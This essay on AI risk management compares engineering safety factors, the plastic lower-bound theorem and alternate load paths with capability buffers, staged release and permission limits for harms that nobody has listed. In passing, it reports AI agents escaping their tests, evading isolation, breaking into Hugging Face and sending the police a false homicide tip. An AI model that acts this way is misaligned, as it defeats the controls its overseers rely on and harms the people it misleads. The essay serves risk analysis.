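Defenders can repair a harm pathway only after somebody notices it. Until then, the only protection comes from margins chosen for other reasons. In structures, those margins can protect well. Suppose the steel column that yields at 300 kilonewtons and buckles at 180 is a solid round bar, and its designers make it 10% thicker to guard against yielding. The yield load depends on the area of the bar, so it rises by 21%. The buckling load depends on the fourth power of the diameter, so it rises by 46%. The safety factor against buckling goes from 1.2 to nearly 1.8, even if nobody has ever calculated it. A stronger grade of steel would also have guarded against yielding, but the buckling factor would have stayed at 1.2.

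Developers have a similar choice. A company worried about biological weapons can release a weaker model, which will also be less able in fields the company never assessed. Or it can train the model to refuse dangerous biology questions and release it at full strength in everything else. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that measures aimed at each listed ability, even if they work, may not extend to other abilities. A buffer gives incidental protection only while the developer is holding back the model itself. Companies often respond to a threshold by adding safeguards instead, so a buffer may not protect against pathways they never assessed.

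### Fifty domains nobody assessed

How much that helps depends on how closely abilities rise together. Suppose that, across the models a developer might build, scores in every domain follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harm becomes possible in each domain at a score of 2. The developer assesses one domain and holds the model at a score *s* there. If *r* is the correlation between that domain and an unassessed one, the model's score in the unassessed domain has a mean of *rs* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The danger line is therefore

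(2 − *rs*) / √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations above the mean.

With the model held at 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the line is 2/0.6, or 3.3, standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of passing it is about 0.0004. With a correlation of 0.3, the line is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability is about 0.018. A searcher who can try 50 such domains needs only one to be over the line. The probability that at least one is over the line is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰, or about 2%, at the higher correlation and about 60% at the lower one.

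| Correlation | One domain, model held at 2 (no buffer) | One domain, model held at 0 | At least one of 50 domains, model held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 1.8% | 60% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the buffer makes the model about 600 times less likely to be dangerous in a given unassessed domain. At 0.3 it makes the model only about four times less likely to be dangerous, and at zero it has no effect. Collman and colleagues argue that a model that has crossed a listed threshold may well have crossed unlisted ones too. The column for a model with no buffer shows this becoming more likely as the correlation rises.

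The example depends most on the assumption that the danger line in an unassessed domain is no lower than 2. Nobody can check this for a harm nobody has thought of. If the line were at 1, the probability for a single domain would be 5% at the higher correlation and 15% at the lower. A searcher who could try 50 domains would then find a dangerous one 91% of the time at the higher correlation and almost always at the lower. Some harms need very little ability. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was capable of sending the police a false tip about a homicide.

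The score of 0 must also be the model's real level, including any capability that later elicitation brings out. A new harness that added one point in every unassessed domain would have the same effect as lowering all the danger lines to 1.

The 60% figure assumes that the 50 domains are independent once the assessed score is known. If many of them also depend on some other ability, such as working through long tasks without help, they will tend to cross the line together. The chance that at least one does so is then lower than 60%, but a model that is dangerous in one domain may be dangerous in several.

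Scores may not follow a bell curve, either. The 0.0004 is more sensitive to the exact shape than the 0.018 because it comes from the far end of the distribution, where engineers have the least confidence in their statistics. The example may also overstate how dangerous a real searcher would be, because it assumes that the searcher tries every domain, recognizes the dangerous one, and can cause harm through ability alone, without a laboratory, money or accomplices.

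### How closely abilities rise together

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. With a correlation of 0.68, the example gives a probability of about 0.3% for one unassessed domain and 15% for fifty. (This treats a correlation of rankings as a correlation of scores, which makes little difference here.)

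Other analyses also found that one general factor dominates. Ruan and colleagues reported in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that three components, one of them general ability, explained about 97% of the variation in a set of standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributed 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks.

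Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 at practically anything, so a dataset that includes both will show a high correlation between two benchmarks whatever they measure. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was wide enough that there may have been no fall. Zhu also cites a study by Kearns in which removing the effect of model size lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

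Using only the adjusted figures would be too pessimistic. A developer that holds back its whole model stays at an earlier point on a trend that has been raising nearly every ability, so the trend is part of the protection. The adjusted figures matter more for models of about the same age, because one may be much better than the others at something nobody tested.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured a mean correlation of 0.90 among four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 0.43 for those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. With a correlation of 0.43, the probability for fifty domains would be about 49%. But the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's larger sample from July 2026 shows no such drop.

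All of these benchmarks measure abilities that somebody wanted to measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why the scores correlate. A single deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on everything their customers want at once. The essay finds a little evidence for the second in a smaller component that mostly picks out Claude models, which are strong at agentic work and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic seems to have made them that way on purpose.

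If developers' choices explain most of the correlation, it may not extend to an unlisted harm that depends on an ability nobody has trained. The model would probably be weak in that ability, which would itself offer protection. But most of the misuse found so far has relied on programming, conversation and persistence, and developers work hard on all three. A narrow model could also be an exception to the correlation, because, as Epoch AI notes, a highly specialized model may score low on its general index while being very capable in its own field.

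*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) provides the evidence closest to actual danger. It found that models' knowledge of hazardous material correlated strongly with general ability, at 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. However, these figures come from older models and multiple-choice questions in fields that were already on developers' lists.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general ability had little to do with how readily it chose a dangerous course of action. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), an earlier study of six models found almost no correlation (0.055) between which models manipulated people most in one setting and which did in another. A weaker model might have been unable to break into Hugging Face, but nothing suggests it would have been less willing to try.

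### Whether a margin should answer for the unknown

Engineers have argued for decades about whether a safety margin should cover dangers that nobody can estimate. Probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the estimated probabilities of failure, tends to make such a margin look like waste. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and that the money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the analysis may be wrong, with disastrous results.

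*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers need both methods. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors are indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to.

That is a good reason to have some margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. For lifeboats the rule is obvious: one seat for everyone aboard. A developer holding back a model because of unknown dangers has no such rule, and could in principle hold it back forever.

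AI companies face the same uncertainty. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), Gipiškis and colleagues count false negatives, where a company wrongly concludes that it has dealt with a risk, among the greatest challenges in risk assessment. They suggest that companies stay agile and track new risks as they emerge during a model's development. This helps a company react to an unexpected risk but doesn't give it a buffer beforehand.

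In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest building in a margin in advance by setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for models whose parameters anyone will be able to download. They give three reasons: risk estimates are uncertain, testers may not elicit everything a model can do, and the categories of AI risk keep growing in number and scale. Only the third is very relevant to unlisted harms. Holding a model halfway to expert level in biology gives the same incidental protection in other areas as holding any other model at that level, and that protection depends on the same correlations.

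Collman and colleagues go further and want developers to publish a number for the whole risk, including the part nobody has identified, even if the number is a guess. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that several emphasized identifying particular risks instead of estimating the total. They contrast this with mature industries, which assume that "we have probably missed something important". Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the subject well enough, even though its policy has a clause on unevaluated threat models.

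Companies have some evidence about how often unidentified dangers surprise them, even though a guess about any one such danger is worth very little. Suppose a developer has had to add two new categories of harm a year. If new categories arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next six months is about 63% (1 − *e*⁻¹). The developer then has reason to expect a surprise and to keep people free to deal with it, but it can't infer from the rate how bad the surprise will be or how large a buffer would absorb it.

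A more formal approach has the same difficulty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a document in which a developer has to argue that a model is safe enough, and everyone presumes it isn't until the argument succeeds. The buffer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and harnesses, and for further training with more than 10% of the original computation. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch's safety target is less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

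The target covers any cause, listed or not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the list is missing a pathway that would cause a disaster of this size once in a thousand years. That contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per year, which is a hundred times the limit before counting the listed dangers. To meet the target, a developer would need to be extraordinarily confident in its list, and I don't know of any testing method that could justify that confidence. The sketch is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues don't claim it would be sufficient.

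### Protection that needs no list

Some structural protection doesn't depend on anyone listing what might go wrong. The lower-bound theorem of plastic design, from the mid-20th century, is a clear example. If a designer can find any pattern of internal forces that balances the loads without exceeding the material's strength anywhere, the structure will carry those loads, even if the real forces follow a different pattern.

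Take a steel beam 8 meters long, built into a wall at each end and carrying 80 kilonewtons spread evenly along it. The load bends the beam most at the walls and in the middle. Engineers measure bending as a moment, in kilonewton-meters, and for the forces to balance, the moment at the walls and the moment in the middle must add up to

load × length / 8 = 80 × 8 / 8 = 80

How the 80 divides depends on the walls. If they are perfectly rigid, the usual elastic calculation gives about 53 at the walls and 27 in the middle. If the beam can resist 50 at any point, then by the theorem it will stand even though 53 exceeds that limit, because 40 and 40 also add up to 80 and both are below 50. The steel at the walls reaches 50, bends a little further without losing strength, and leaves 30 for the middle. The beam collapses only when all three places reach 50, at a load of 100 kilonewtons, so its safety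 factor is 1.25.

Suppose one wall sinks slightly, or the builders had to force the beam into place. Either would change the forces inside the beam, but the collapse load would still be 100, even if the designer had never considered either possibility.

The theorem holds only if the steel is ductile, meaning it can keep bending at full strength without cracking. A glass beam would break at the walls. No part may buckle first, and the beam must not sag so far that its changed shape alters the balance of forces. The calculation must also include the real loads, which must be applied steadily and not so often that the steel cracks from fatigue. Designers can use the theorem without knowing how a structure carries its load, but they still have to be right about the load. The theorem would not have applied to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, where a steady wind fed a growing motion.

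Alternate load paths protect against some of those mistakes. The Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City lacked them. On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb exploded in front of the building, and 168 people died. Along the front, a large girder at the third floor carried the load from the columns above it to fewer, widely spaced columns at street level. The American Society of Civil Engineers and the Federal Emergency Management Agency concluded that the bomb destroyed one of those street-level columns and that two of its neighbors probably failed as well. The girder had no other way to carry its load, so the floors above collapsed. The building lost about half of its usable space, mostly because of the collapse rather than the explosion itself.

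An engineer can check for this by removing a column in the calculation and seeing whether the rest of the building stands. The check is the same whether a bomb, a truck or a gas explosion removed the column. The investigators also found that much of what engineers do to strengthen buildings against earthquakes would have helped against the bomb, which is another example of incidental protection.

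Such a check still requires a list of the damage to test for, though not of its causes. A building that can stand after losing any one column may collapse after losing three.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

No theorem of this kind exists for AI models, and there is a reason to doubt that one could. A ductile beam stands if it can carry the load safely in any way, so an engineer who finds one safe way has learned a great deal about the beam. But a model can cause harm if any way of using it, or any way it could complete a task, is harmful, so finding one safe way proves almost nothing about the model.

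Alternate load paths have closer equivalents in AI, because a developer can limit the damage without knowing its cause, for example by releasing a model in stages. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an unlisted pathway in the first month. The chance that somebody finds it is about 10% with 1,000 vetted users, and almost certain with a million. It is also easier to question a smaller group of users and revoke their access.

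Staged access works less well for harms that appear only at scale. A hundred pedestrians would not have set the Millennium Bridge swaying, and a small trial of the dating-app fraud might have looked like ordinary role-play. Staged access doesn't help with harm that occurs before release, as happened at Hugging Face, and it ends if the developer publishes the parameters.

A developer can also limit an agent's permissions. An agent that can't send email or spend money can't do harm that way, whatever it is trying to achieve. This is probably the closest match to a structure that limits a collapse, because it restricts the consequences without requiring anyone to predict the agent's behavior. But it works only if the agent can't get around the restrictions. OpenAI meant its agents to stay off the internet and work alone, and they did neither. Limited permissions also do little to prevent harm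 that a person carries out with the model's answers, since that person supplies the email account and the money.

The equivalent of removing a column is assuming that a safeguard has already failed. Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because people can get around nearly all of them or train them away. A developer could test its other barriers the same way, by asking what an agent could reach if the sandbox were open or if all the agents could talk to each other. This test would not have required anyone to predict the message board, but someone would still have had to doubt that the agents were isolated.

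Several independent barriers are better than one because the others can still work if one fails for a reason nobody foresaw. Hansson gives the example of the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which seals the waste in copper canisters, surrounds them with clay and buries them deep in rock. If the copper fails, the clay and rock remain. He also argues that the Titanic's watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats. For AI, some barriers are outside the model, such as patched software and screening by companies that sell DNA. These can reduce harm from any model, including one that nobody assessed.

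All these barriers are weaker against a searcher than against chance. Suppose each of three barriers fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But a searcher can work on them one at a time and keep what has already succeeded. If one method gets through all three, the second and third barriers add little protection.

### Bridge and model compared

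A safety factor and a capability buffer can each be the worse protection against an unlisted danger, depending on what goes wrong.

| | Which margin does worse | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of encounter | The buffer, when ordinary use would rarely supply the trigger | Firm for listed harms, thin for unlisted ones |
| Time to encounter | Usually the buffer | Fairly firm for software, weak for laboratory work |
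| Repetition | The buffer | The firmest of the five |
| Severity | The buffer, if the worst forecasts are right | Weak |
| Repair | The safety factor against a hosted model, the buffer for a downloadable one | Firm on speed, weaker on whether repairs are complete |

Search matters most when the trigger is rare. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, ordinary use of one unassessed domain meets a danger 1.8% of the time, while a search through fifty domains finds one 60% of the time. Testers and attackers have repeatedly found ways around safeguards on listed harms. It is much harder to identify cases where people found a harm that nobody had considered, and the closest examples are the agents' escapes from their tests. The comparison can favor the model when the trigger is common, as with the Millennium Bridge, which swayed without anyone searching for a way to make it sway.

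An unmodeled structural failure can happen sooner than one found by adversarial search. The same bridge met its unlisted failure mode within hours, while OpenAI's agents took weeks to go from improvised messages to an attack. On average, though, search should make a rare danger occur sooner, since a software trial may take seconds and a bridge is tested only as the weather changes. Laboratory steps slow an AI-assisted search to something closer to the pace of the researchers who broke model dams.

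AI harm pathways and structural failure modes differ most clearly in how they repeat. Wind has to expose a shared weakness in each bridge separately, whereas anyone who uses the same model can reuse a working attack. The agents at Hugging Face and the groups that took up the 2025 espionage method are direct evidence that attacks spread, although some of those groups may have had the idea independently.

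Collman and colleagues observe that a failed bridge can't kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. The documented AI incidents have been far less severe. The agents that broke out of their tests obtained some data and wasted people's time, while the floods from the Möhne and Eder dams killed more than a thousand people. Unlisted harms may also be milder than listed ones, because developers try to list the worst dangers first. But a serious danger may look like nothing anyone has ranked. A buffer limits severity only to the extent that severe harm requires general ability, and the correlations can't show how far it does for a harm nobody has described.

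A model is easier to repair than a bridge as long as its developer controls it. The reverse is true once the model has been downloaded, because a city can close its bridge but a developer cannot shut down other people's copies. The speed of a repair is also easier to establish than its completeness. OpenAI's agents soon found a way past the company's first repair, whereas pedestrians have not searched for another way to make the Millennium Bridge sway.
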